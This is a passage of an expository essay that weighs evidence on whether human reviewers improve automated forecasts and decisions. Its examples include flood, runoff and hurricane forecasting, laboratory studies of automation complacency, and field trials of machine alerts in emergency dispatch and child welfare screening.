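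Suppose the average error in flood peaks is 30% for machine learning and 20% for CNRFC (invented figures). If the physical model alone would have had an error of 22%, the forecasters account for only 2 points of the 10-point difference. If it would have had an error of 35%, they reduced the error by 15 points, which is more than the whole difference. Machine learning's error is 10 points higher than CNRFC's in both cases.

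CNRFC also has information that may explain part of its lead. Reservoir operators tell the centre how much water they plan to release, and it includes these plans in its forecasts for the rivers downstream. A program without them would do badly below a large dam, so even a forecaster with poor judgement could beat it there. An agency could give the plans to an automated program, so this part of the lead need not depend on a person.

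*Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting* (McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) also compared machine forecasts with official National Weather Service forecasts, and found almost the reverse pattern. The human forecasters were more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours, and the machine-learning model was significantly better after that. The model is a neural network that first estimates the current state of the river basin from recent rain, temperature and flow, then uses that estimate to predict future flow. This resembles what a hydrologist does when correcting soil moisture, and may be why the network stayed accurate for longer.

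The findings of McEachran and colleagues fit what hydrologists know about what makes forecasts accurate. In *Scientific Verification of Deterministic River Stage Forecasts*, Welles and Sorooshian (2009) recreated four years of forecasts for three river basins in Oklahoma and Missouri, switching parts of the process on and off. Accuracy at short lead times came from careful calibration and a correct starting state, while accuracy for high water at longer lead times came mostly from the rainfall forecast. A hydrologist who corrects the starting state should therefore help most in the first hours, and less as the forecast depends more on future rain.

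The two machine-learning studies used different models and different sets of official forecasts, so neither refutes the other. Together they give an agency little reason to expect either people or machines to be more accurate at every lead time. To find out which does better on its own rivers, the agency would have to compare their forecasts there for a few flood seasons, using only the information available when each forecast was due.

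### Do the corrections help?

Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing the corrections themselves. One of the four researchers worked at the Ohio River Forecast Center. For floods from 1990 to 2018 in four watersheds of the Ohio River Valley, they varied the inputs that hydrologists there most often change. They used seven levels of past rainfall, five of soil moisture and seven versions of the unit hydrograph, which gave 245 possible combinations, and compared the resulting flood peaks with the observed ones.

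In winter, the model did best with no changes. In summer, changing the unit hydrograph could improve the forecast, but the researchers could not say with confidence which change to make. They concluded that the corrections did not systematically improve flood forecasts, and questioned making them as standard procedure. Improving calibration or rainfall estimates might be a more efficient use of effort.

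This seriously challenges the usual view of the forecaster's contribution, but the researchers tested fixed changes, not the choices forecasters had made. The Ohio study rules out a simple rule for corrections, but it does not test whether forecasters can tell one storm from another. Suppose an uncorrected model predicts the peak 20% too low in half of all storms and 20% too high in the other half. Raising every forecast by 20 points removes the error in half the storms and doubles it in the rest, so the average error stays at 20%. A forecaster who adjusted each forecast by 20 points and chose the right direction three times out of four would halve the average error to 10%, while one who guessed the direction would leave it at 20%.

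The study also left out future rainfall, and it covered a milder landscape than the Sierra Nevada, where the snow line can determine whether a storm causes a flood. It still gives forecasters a reason to be cautious about adjusting soil moisture. When the National Weather Service calibrates its models, it deliberately lets them overestimate soil moisture somewhat so that they do not underestimate floods. A forecaster who lowers the model's soil moisture to match low river flow could remove that margin just before a storm.

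Direct evidence is scarce partly because nobody can easily repeat a forecaster's work. Welles and Sorooshian used an automatic method in place of manual corrections in their experiment because recreating the manual ones would have been too expensive and not objective. They thought the substitute adequate for simple basins fed by rain, but noted that forecasters can use more information than software where snow, upstream flows or reservoirs matter. All three matter in California. *Evaluation of the National Weather Service Operational Hydrologic Model and Forecasts* (2006) examined both the model and the forecasters' predictions on California's American River, but it tested how well the model reproduced past daily flows rather than how well it forecast them.

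Comparing forecasts before and after human adjustment, as was done for Australian influenza, would settle much of this. The National Weather Service's recommended archive includes rainfall forecasts, model inputs and everything a centre issues, but not a separate run without the forecaster's changes.

Another approach is to write down the forecaster's reasoning so that a program can repeat it. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) describes a system that uses large language models, constrained by hydrological rules, to compare a new flood with similar past ones. It estimates likely ranges for the flood's peak and total volume, and these guide the choice of settings for an ordinary hydrological model. Human forecasters review the result before any warning goes out. In tests on the South Yamhill River, the observed peaks and volumes fell within the estimated ranges, and the simulations of several floods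 improved. The tests covered only one river, and a system that relies on similar past floods may help little when a storm has no precedent. But because the system's steps can be repeated, researchers could measure what each one contributes.

Rainfall forecasts provide better evidence, because both the forecasters' maps and the models' maps have been kept. The Weather Prediction Center has compared the two for every year from 1993 to 2024. It uses the threat score, which is the number of correct predictions of an event divided by the sum of correct predictions, misses and false alarms. If a model correctly predicts an inch of rain in 50 places, misses it in 50 and wrongly predicts it in 100, its score is 50/200, or 0.25.

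Over roughly two decades up to 2013, the center's forecasters scored 20% to 40% higher than the two main American models at predicting an inch of rain on the first day of the forecast. They scored 5% to 15% higher than the leading European model. If a model scored 0.25, a score 20% to 40% higher would be 0.30 to 0.35.

These figures compare machine output with a human product over a long period. But a raw run of a single model is a fairly weak baseline, because software can average several models or remove their usual biases without a person. The smaller gain over the European model supports this, since a better model leaves less to correct. The figures also predate the recent AI weather models, so they can't be used to judge whether a forecaster would still add as much.

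### Seasonal runoff in the Sierra Nevada

Machine learning has done better against California's official forecasts of seasonal runoff, a slower problem. The state's Bulletin 120 predicts how much water will run off the mountains from April to July, when most of the snow melts. Reservoir managers and farmers rely on it. It uses a separate regression equation for each watershed, relating runoff to rain and snow, and assumes that the snowpack peaks on 1 April. The state has since added snow measurements from aircraft, physical models and weather outlooks for the next 6 to 10 days. As the climate warms, rain falls on snow more often and the old relationships become less reliable, a form of dataset shift.

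Lopez-Gomez, Brenner and Schneider (2026), in *Probabilistic Seasonal Streamflow Forecasting Across California's Sierra Nevada Watersheds with Agentic AI*, used an AI agent to find data, study earlier methods and write a forecasting model. A second AI system then repeatedly rewrote the code to improve its score. The researchers trained the model on data from 1981 to 2020 and tested it on 2021 to 2025. The model's average error, measured by quantile loss (closely related to the weighted interval score), was 29% lower than Bulletin 120's for forecasts issued in February and 11% lower for those issued in March. In spring, the two were about equally accurate.

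| | Flood forecasts (Tran and colleagues) | Seasonal runoff (Lopez-Gomez and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | River flow, including flood peaks | Total runoff from April to July, as if there were no dams |
| Lead time | 1 to 96 hours | 1 to 6 months |
| Places | 50 locations in California and Nevada | 23 Sierra Nevada watersheds |
| Test period | 2012–2022 | 2021–2025 |
| Official forecast | Physical model run by forecasters | Bulletin 120 |
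| Result | Official forecasts generally better, except at very short lead times | Machine learning better in February and March, about level in spring |

A storm that arrives six hours late moves the flood peak by hours and may cause an evacuation to start at the wrong time, but it hardly changes the seasonal total for April to July. The seasonal model also predicts natural flow, with the effect of dams removed, so it doesn't need the release plans that CNRFC collects from reservoir operators. There are also weeks to check the data, so nobody has to correct a faulty gauge overnight.

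The advantage early in the year probably reflects how much is still unknown then. In February, the forecast has to allow for a wide range of further snowfall. By April, most of the snow is on the ground, where the state can measure it, so a more sophisticated model improves the forecast less.

Five years is a short test. The 23 watersheds give 115 seasonal totals, but they share the same winters, so one unusual year affects them all. The researchers also built the model after those winters had passed, though they withheld the data from 2021 to 2025, whereas the Bulletin 120 forecasts were made as those years happened.

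People did much to shape the new model but had no part in its individual forecasts. The researchers rejected a snow dataset that went back only to 2003. They also told the agent to leave out climate indices that reduced errors on the training data but increased them in other years. Later they discarded neural networks that had good overall scores but were unreliable at some lead times. Because this kind of review takes place once, before the model goes into use, it would not catch a later gauge failure. It suits a forecast that few people need to change at short notice.

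### Hurricanes in 2025

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center read the output of many models and then write an official forecast of a storm's track and intensity (its strongest sustained winds). In 2025, they also had forecasts from a new Google DeepMind model throughout the season.

ClickOrlando's *The future of forecasting* (2026), which reports on the center's own evaluation, says that track errors in the official forecasts were below the recent five-year average at every lead time. The season was difficult, with three Category 5 hurricanes and several storms that strengthened rapidly. *New Publication*, the research institute CIRA's summary of the evaluation, says that track errors in the eastern North Pacific were 15% to 30% below the 2020 to 2024 average, a record. Intensity errors there were also below average at all lead times.

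CIRA reports that DeepMind's model forecast both track and intensity in the North Atlantic better than most of the other guidance available to the forecasters. That guidance included physical weather models, statistical models and consensus aids, which combine several models and are usually hard to beat. The intensity result is perhaps more useful, because a storm that strengthens quickly near land leaves little time to evacuate.

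This ranking compares DeepMind with other guidance, not with the official forecast. The low official errors also do not show that the new model caused the improvement, because track forecasts have been getting better for decades and storms are easier to predict in some seasons than in others.

Even a direct comparison would not test forecasters working independently of DeepMind, because they had seen its output. ClickOrlando says they use models as a guide because no single model is always right. If DeepMind places a storm 60 miles too far east and the other models place it 140 miles too far west, a forecaster who takes the midpoint is only 40 miles off, closer than any of the models. If both errors are to the east, the midpoint is 100 miles off, which is worse than DeepMind's forecast.

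Over a season, the official forecast could therefore be better than the best model because the forecasters blended their guidance well, or worse because they trusted a new model too little. After a good season, they may also trust the model too much, and meteorologists warned long ago that forecasters would come to rely on their guidance. To judge the forecasters' contribution, the center would need to compare the official forecast with an automatic blend of the same guidance, for the same storms and at the same hours. The center evaluates its forecasts after each season ends, so comparable figures for 2026 are not yet available.

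## Laboratory evidence on automation complacency

Agency records seldom show whether a forecaster examined a model's output or merely passed it on. In a laboratory, by contrast, researchers can decide when an automated system will fail and count how many people notice. In the best-known experiments, from aviation research in the 1990s, participants often missed the failures of a system that usually worked, even when the correct information was on their screen. Forecast reviewers have a harder task because the outcome is not yet known at the time of review.

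### Automation of constant and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

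For some participants, the automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures than those with the changing one. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently with either routine.

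The lapse therefore depended on other work competing for attention. It also seems to have depended on the routine's accuracy staying constant, since the constant condition included a routine that was consistently poor. An ensemble whose accuracy changes from one winter to the next, as California's has, might keep its reviewers more alert than a steadier one, although a yearly change is much harder to notice than one every ten minutes.

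### Missed events and wrong prompts

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that measured two errors separately: missing an event because the machine did not announce it, and following the machine when it was wrong. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone.

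Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at a gauge would have shown the error. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one person followed none.

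On average, these students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. People can evidently doubt a machine in general without checking it at a given moment, although students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) thought the results should set off alarm bells about the automation of cockpits. But students with the aid did better overall, as the average numbers of correct responses show. (The figure for wrong instructions in the last column follows from the group's total.)

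| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, people gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. At those rates, the aid would have helped overall as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five, assuming that people did not check more often as failures became more common.

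This assumes that every error does equal harm. If an error on the 12 failures did twice as much harm as any other, the aid would have been slightly worse than no aid. A similar problem arises with an epidemic model that is accurate in most weeks but fails at turning points, when hospitals most need a forecast.

### Why people stop checking

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes lapses in monitoring automation mainly to competition between tasks. People shift their attention from the automated task to the tasks they must do themselves.

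Checking also rarely finds anything. If each check takes five minutes, a perfect checker spends a little over four hours per error found when one forecast in 50 is bad, and almost 17 hours when one in 200 is bad. Someone who checks less as the model improves may be using time sensibly, until conditions change and the old error rate no longer applies.

Practice does not eliminate automation complacency, even in experts. A good system is right on most days, so each uneventful shift strengthens an expert's expectation that the next will be uneventful too.

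Agreeing with a forecast also takes less work than disagreeing, because a reviewer who disagrees has to find a reason, work out a better figure and defend it to colleagues. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44) and follow more wrong instructions (0.66). They reported this feeling in a questionnaire after the flights, however, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

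Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised displays and found that they were likely to "remember" seeing information they had expected but that had not been there. An agency that interviews a reviewer after a bad forecast may therefore get a sincere but mistaken account of what the reviewer checked. A record of which charts the reviewer opened would be better evidence.

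Skitka's group then tested whether training or a second person would help. 144 students flew either alone or in pairs, with the same kind of aid. One group was told it could check the aid's instructions, another was told it must, and a third was taught about both kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

Learning about the errors reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 of six to 2.59, but did not reduce the number of missed events. Being told to check, the word on the screen and the second person made no reliable difference to either type of error.

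The result for pairs is a concern for agencies that add another busy person to a forecast's distribution list. It is weak evidence about a second reviewer who has time to check the forecast, because the second student also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which simulated a co-pilot's other duties.

### Snellman's warning to weather forecasters

As early as 1977, Leonard Snellman warned in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* that a forecaster could come to work, accept the computer's guidance, put it into words and go home without using any meteorological knowledge. Snellman, who was then in charge of scientific services in the National Weather Service's Western Region, called this habit "meteorological cancer" because he thought it was slowly spreading.

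He put much of the blame on incentives. Forecasters who departed from the guidance and were wrong usually drew criticism, but managers seldom praised those who departed from it and were right. Following the guidance was therefore safer for forecasters' careers, even when they disagreed with it.

Snellman admitted that his evidence of a decline was thin. The accuracy of Chicago's forecasts had slipped slightly over six years and then recovered over two. The slip might have come from forecasters no longer thinking, and the recovery from better guidance. He joked that his leaving the Chicago office in 1951 could equally explain an earlier improvement there.

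He described a programme in which the Western Region, from December 1975, compared each office's rain probabilities with those from model output statistics, a method that converts a weather model's output into local forecasts. Every week the region sent the offices a ranking by how much they had improved on those statistical forecasts. To limit the work, it scored only two stations in each office's area.

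The comparison used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. If the guidance gives a 30% chance of rain, the forecaster gives 60%, and it rains, the guidance scores 0.49 and the forecaster scores 0.16. The forecaster therefore gets credit for correctly departing from the guidance, which did not happen under the usual incentives.

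The forecasters' lead over the guidance had been shrinking until the programme began, but it grew again in the programme's first winter. Snellman reported that the region issued its best rain forecasts to date that winter. The forecasters improved on the guidance by more than ever before in the later parts of the forecast, which ran to about 40 hours.

This is encouraging evidence that reviewers check more carefully when someone scores their changes. But it covers only one winter and includes no comparison with a region that lacked the programme. Snellman also openly wanted to defend the forecaster's role. The guidance left a lot of room for correction, since its rain probabilities for the region were only 25% better than long-term averages.

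At airports, forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when cloud came below 1,000 feet, compared with 11% for the guidance, but the official scoring method rated the two about equal. A forecaster judged by that method would have had little reason to work on the cases that mattered most to pilots.

*The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*, from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, argues that temperature guidance is excellent almost all the time and that changing it by a degree or two wastes effort. A forecaster may be able to make a big difference to only about 14 of the 730 forecasts of daily highs and lows in a year, so the useful skill is recognising the days when a change would help.

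The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Snellman did not want forecasters to change all of the guidance, but he doubted they could recognise an exceptional day if they followed it on every other day. He compared them to athletes expected to play in important games without ever practising.

Reliance on guidance has grown since then. *The Future of Humans*, an article by members of the forecasting community, found this particularly evident from the late 1990s, when forecasters began to fill a gridded forecast database from model output. That database now starts from the National Blend of Models, which combines many models automatically, according to the National Weather Service's *NBM Webinar Notes* (2026). Manual changes are already relatively limited, and the service wants the blend to become the primary forecast so that forecasters can spend more time on dangerous weather and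 on advising officials.

Leaving only some situations to people may well be a sensible use of their time, but the blend of models is weakest in those situations. By design, it weakens the signal of a major event that appears in only some of its models. A forecaster has to notice that signal in the individual models, probably after many days in a row when checking them made no difference.

Improving a system can also remove clues that something is wrong. Earlier versions of the blend could predict 9.84 inches of rain at a place while giving a 4% chance of more than five inches. Anyone who compared the two figures would have known at least one was wrong. The new version derives both from the same data, so they agree. This makes the forecast more useful, but reviewers can no longer detect errors by comparing the two figures.

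### Experiments with AI advice

Newer studies cover decisions made with AI advice in general. The largest summary is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people without AI, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI, would have done alone.

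Combinations of people and AI systems tended to perform worse than the better of the two alone on decision tasks, and did better on tasks that involved creating content. Combining them also improved on that baseline when people were better than the AI system at the task, and fell below it when the system was better. Presumably, people who are worse at the task than the system overrule good advice too often, while people who are better at it can tell when the advice is wrong.

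For a health department, this means that having a reviewer matters less than whether the reviewer has information the model lacks. An epidemiologist may be better than the model at judging a count distorted by a laboratory's closure, but worse at predicting next month's admissions, where she would probably make more forecasts worse than better. The AI systems in these experiments are now several years old. If newer ones outperform people at more tasks, people and AI together may do worse than the AI alone more often, unless people learn when to defer.

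Public officials may defer to algorithms less readily than the aviation experiments suggest. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed a prediction from an algorithm no more often than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a social group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

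The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who also showed no general deference to the algorithm. Unlike the earlier participants, they did not favour advice that matched stereotypes, so the evidence from officials does not confirm the earlier finding of selective agreement. The researchers suspect that the officials were cautious because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. The experiments also compared an algorithm with an expert, so they could not detect overreliance that was equal for both.

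Selective agreement is still a plausible danger in forecasting. A reviewer who expects an ordinary influenza season may examine an alarming forecast closely but readily accept a reassuring one. This may have happened in Australia in July 2017, when the experts agreed with the model's forecast.

In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people classified three diseases with help from an AI system trained on either balanced data or data in which some diseases were much more common than others. People were less able to judge when to rely on the system when it had been trained on the unbalanced data. This effect and people's tendency to neglect how common each disease was reinforced each other. An archive of influenza seasons is also unbalanced, because it contains many ordinary winters and few pandemics. However, this was a small online study of classification.

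*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports the experiments closest to an emergency manager's decision. In two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, people decided whether to close a school, which was required if more than about six inches of snow fell. The automated forecast indicated the correct decision either 70% or 90% of the time, and some participants also saw the raw data behind it.

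In Short's study, more reliable forecasts led participants to trust them more, depend on them more and make more accurate decisions. But participants tended to depend on the highly reliable forecasts less than they should have. This under-reliance is the opposite of what the aviation students showed, and the tasks may explain the difference. The students had several jobs at once and could accept a prompt without thinking. Short's participants made one decision at a time and had enough attention left to second-guess the forecast.

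None of these experiments measured how carefully epidemiologists check an epidemic forecast. They show how attention and advice can interact, but the rates at which students missed gauge events do not estimate how often a health department misses a bad forecast. Studies of call handlers and hospital staff at work are closer to health department conditions, but researchers can seldom control when the machine fails.

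### Remedies and their cost in time

Reviewers must be able to fit any remedy into a shift. In the table, a reviewer is assumed to spend four minutes on each of 60 forecasts, or four hours in all. The durations are invented, but they show which measures would be hard to keep up during a flood.

| Measure | Assumption | Change in working time |
|---|---|---|
| Record one's own estimate first | 1 minute for each forecast | +60 minutes |
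| Take longer over each decision | 15 seconds for each forecast | +15 minutes |
| Account for changes | 2 minutes for each of 6 overrides | +12 minutes |
| Show uncertainty | 20 seconds of reading for each forecast | +20 minutes |
| Plant errors | 3 errors, 6 minutes each to find and discuss | +18 minutes |
| Review doubtful forecasts only | 12 of the 60 | −192 minutes |

Recording an estimate before seeing the model's takes more work than the other measures, but it has some experimental support. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI system's suggestion, including one in which they made their own decision before seeing it. As a group, the designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which suggests that busy staff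 would soon enter any number to get to the next screen. An agency could ask for estimates on only a sample of forecasts and still learn how often its reviewers and its model independently agree.

Extra time alone can help people catch AI errors. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) describes experiments in which people disagreed with wrong AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds, and 67% when they had 25. The experimenters then gave people more time when the AI system was less confident. This uses reviewers' time efficiently if the system's confidence tracks its accuracy. But if a model is confidently wrong about a new strain, reviewers would get less time for the forecasts that most need their attention.

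The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), however, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that making students answerable for accuracy or overall performance reduced errors of both omission and commission.

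These results and Snellman's weekly rankings support scoring reviewers on the quality of the forecast, including the changes that improved it. Punishing only wrong overrides would teach reviewers not to change the model's forecasts. Reviewers of epidemic forecasts would get feedback much more slowly than Snellman's forecasters did.

Showing uncertainty seems to help people use a forecast well. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), participants decided when to treat roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a predicted temperature. But an uncertainty range also comes from the model, so if the model's assumptions are out of date, the range will probably be wrong along with the central estimate, as it was when Omicron arrived.

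Raw data give the reviewer information that is independent of the model's calculation. Short found a trend towards raw data helping most when the forecast was less reliable. She also summarises a 2023 meta-analysis of experiments, in which showing people more about how an automatic system worked reduced errors by 1.02 standard deviations in routine use but by only 0.44 when the system failed. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a reviewer whose main purpose is to catch failures.

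Planted errors are meant to counter people's expectation that nothing will go wrong. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) exposed some of their 24 participants to rare failures during training on a simulated plant. These participants later checked the system's advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. Planting errors in training is safer than planting them in live forecasts during an emergency, when a false river level that nobody removed could cause an unnecessary evacuation.

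An agency could plant errors in rehearsals, both to train its reviewers and to measure how many errors they catch. The measurement would be imprecise at first. If reviewers caught seven of ten planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones. Reviewers who learn to spot a misplaced decimal point may be no better at noticing that a model's severity estimate is for last year's virus.

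Sending only doubtful forecasts to a person is the only measure that saves time, and it also means that a larger share of the forecasts the reviewer sees are bad. If two forecasts in 100 are bad and both are among the ten that software flags, the reviewer finds an error in one of every five forecasts instead of one in 50. The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues gives some reason to expect that people with fewer competing tasks will monitor better.

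The time saved is useful only if the flags catch the bad forecasts. A reviewer who sees only flagged forecasts cannot find errors that the software missed, and loses the daily practice that Snellman thought forecasters needed. Adding six randomly chosen unflagged forecasts to the 12 in the table would take another 24 minutes. The reviewer would still finish in 72 minutes instead of four hours, and would have some chance of finding an error that the software is not built to detect.

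## Machine scores in a dispatch centre, a hotline and a hospital

In three workplaces, researchers could compare live machine predictions with how busy staff responded to them. Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen received alerts about possible cardiac arrests, call workers at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania saw risk scores, and nurses in Michigan received warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These cases date from 2016 to 2020, so the software is old, but papers from 2026 report newer trials of dispatch and child welfare tools.

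All of these tools assess individual cases, estimating whether a caller's husband is in cardiac arrest or whether a family needs a visit. None forecasts how many people in a city will fall ill, so the error rates don't apply to epidemic or flood forecasts, though some of the reasons for the errors may.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

A dispatcher who realises that a patient's heart has stopped can tell a bystander how to give chest compressions, which can help keep the patient alive until the ambulance comes. Copenhagen's dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, handle about 130,000 emergency calls a year. From September 2018 to the end of 2019, software also monitored the calls, converting speech to text and recalculating the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, it gave no reasons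 for its predictions.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of 5,242 calls in which the software suspected an arrest. About half were randomly assigned to show an alert on the dispatcher's main screen, while for the rest the system recorded the alert but hid it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately. The researchers used the national cardiac arrest registry to find the true cases, and analysed 654 of them.

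| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But across all 169,049 calls it processed, the software flagged 85.0% of arrests, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5%. If the dispatchers who saw the alerts had acted on every one, they would have recognised the other 22 arrests in their group and been about 20 seconds faster on average.

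The trial's design explains part of this. It included only calls that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised nine in ten of those arrests without help. The alerts could therefore have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10. A rough calculation from the counts puts the true effect between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 7, so the trial does not show that the alerts were useless.

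False alarms probably explain more. Cardiac arrest is rare even among emergency calls. In 10,000 calls at Copenhagen's rates, about 66 concern an arrest, and the software flags 56 of them. It also wrongly flags 2.6% of the remaining calls, which adds 258 alerts, so fewer than one alert in five is correct.

An alert was even less reliable when the dispatcher disagreed with it. Dispatchers had already recognised most of the true arrests, and they had also sent the full cardiac arrest response to nearly two-thirds of the false alarms. That leaves 54 arrests that they missed and 1,519 false alarms to which they had sent a lesser response, so an alert that contradicted the dispatcher was right about once in 29 times. This figure is approximate because the two counts cover slightly different sets of calls.

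Dispatchers who ignored such an alert were therefore nearly always right. Whether they relied on the software too little depends on how much worse a missed arrest is than an unnecessary response. Obeying every alert would have meant about 28 extra full responses for each additional arrest recognised, and 2.7% more ambulances dispatched overall. A city with spare ambulances might accept that, but when all of them are busy, some of the extra responses would take ambulances away from other patients.

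Blomberg and colleagues conclude that they should have trained the dispatchers more and that developers should reduce false alerts. Reducing false alerts looks more promising, because the alerts that dispatchers doubt are wrong 28 times out of 29, and it is hard to keep people obeying them.

Dispatchers could also ask callers another question, which the software could not do. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) summarises a later analysis, which found that the Copenhagen software often missed arrests when callers described the symptoms misleadingly, reported normal breathing or had difficulty with the language.

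### A Swedish trial in which dispatchers mostly complied

Lee and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found only one other randomised trial of AI in emergency dispatch. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which ran at two Swedish centres from 2021 to 2024. When an ambulance became free while several low-priority patients were waiting, the software marked the patient with the highest risk score.

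The researchers judged each choice by the patients' first recorded vital signs, most of them measured by the ambulance crew. The ambulance went first to the sickest patient, or to one of those tied for sickest, in 68.3% of cases when dispatchers saw the mark and 62.5% when they did not. Choosing at random would have sent it there in 55.7% of cases.

Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the software had marked in 80.9% of cases, compared with 54.0% when the mark was hidden. One likely reason for this high compliance is that agreeing required no extra ambulance, since the available one was going to one of these patients anyway. In Copenhagen, agreeing with an alert could mean sending two vehicles that might not be needed.

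The Swedish dispatchers' overrides seem to have done harm on balance. Spangler and colleagues estimate that following the software every time would have raised the success rate from 68.3% to 72.2%. Dispatchers overrode the software in 19.1% of cases, so its choice would have been right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs in those cases (3.9 divided by 0.191). This is clearer evidence of under-reliance than the Copenhagen trial provides.

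The display also showed whether the software was confident. Its confident choices would have been right in 78.5% of cases and its other choices in 67.4%, but dispatchers followed the two almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3%), so they apparently made little use of this information. If they had accepted the confident choices and decided the other cases themselves, they would have been right 71.8% of the time, nearly as often as if they had always followed the software.

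The trial's main result is fragile. The trial ended with 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500, and the researchers warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs can change whether the result is statistically significant. Some dispatchers may also have repeated a comparison when the software hid its choice. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias, compared with "some concerns" for Copenhagen. The original plan did not include the estimate for full compliance.

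### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

The software worked as intended in both dispatch trials, but at the child welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused the screen to show wrong scores. The fault created an unintended experiment that would have been unethical to run deliberately.

Call workers there decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that condenses hundreds of items from public records into a score from 1 to 20. One model estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home, and the other estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the report. If a placement score reaches 18, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", but the worker can still decline it with a supervisor's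 approval.

Some of the tool's live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with several earlier reports could be scored as if it had none. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were far too low and others too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from the records and compared them with workers' decisions up to December 2017. Some displayed scores differed from the recalculated ones because information about the adults in a case had changed since the call, not because of the fault.

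Workers declined to investigate 34% of all the cases labelled mandatory. Among the cases labelled by mistake, where the recalculated score did not justify the label, they declined 43% but still investigated the other 57%. The 34% includes the mistaken labels, so the gap between correctly and mistakenly labelled cases was somewhat more than nine points.

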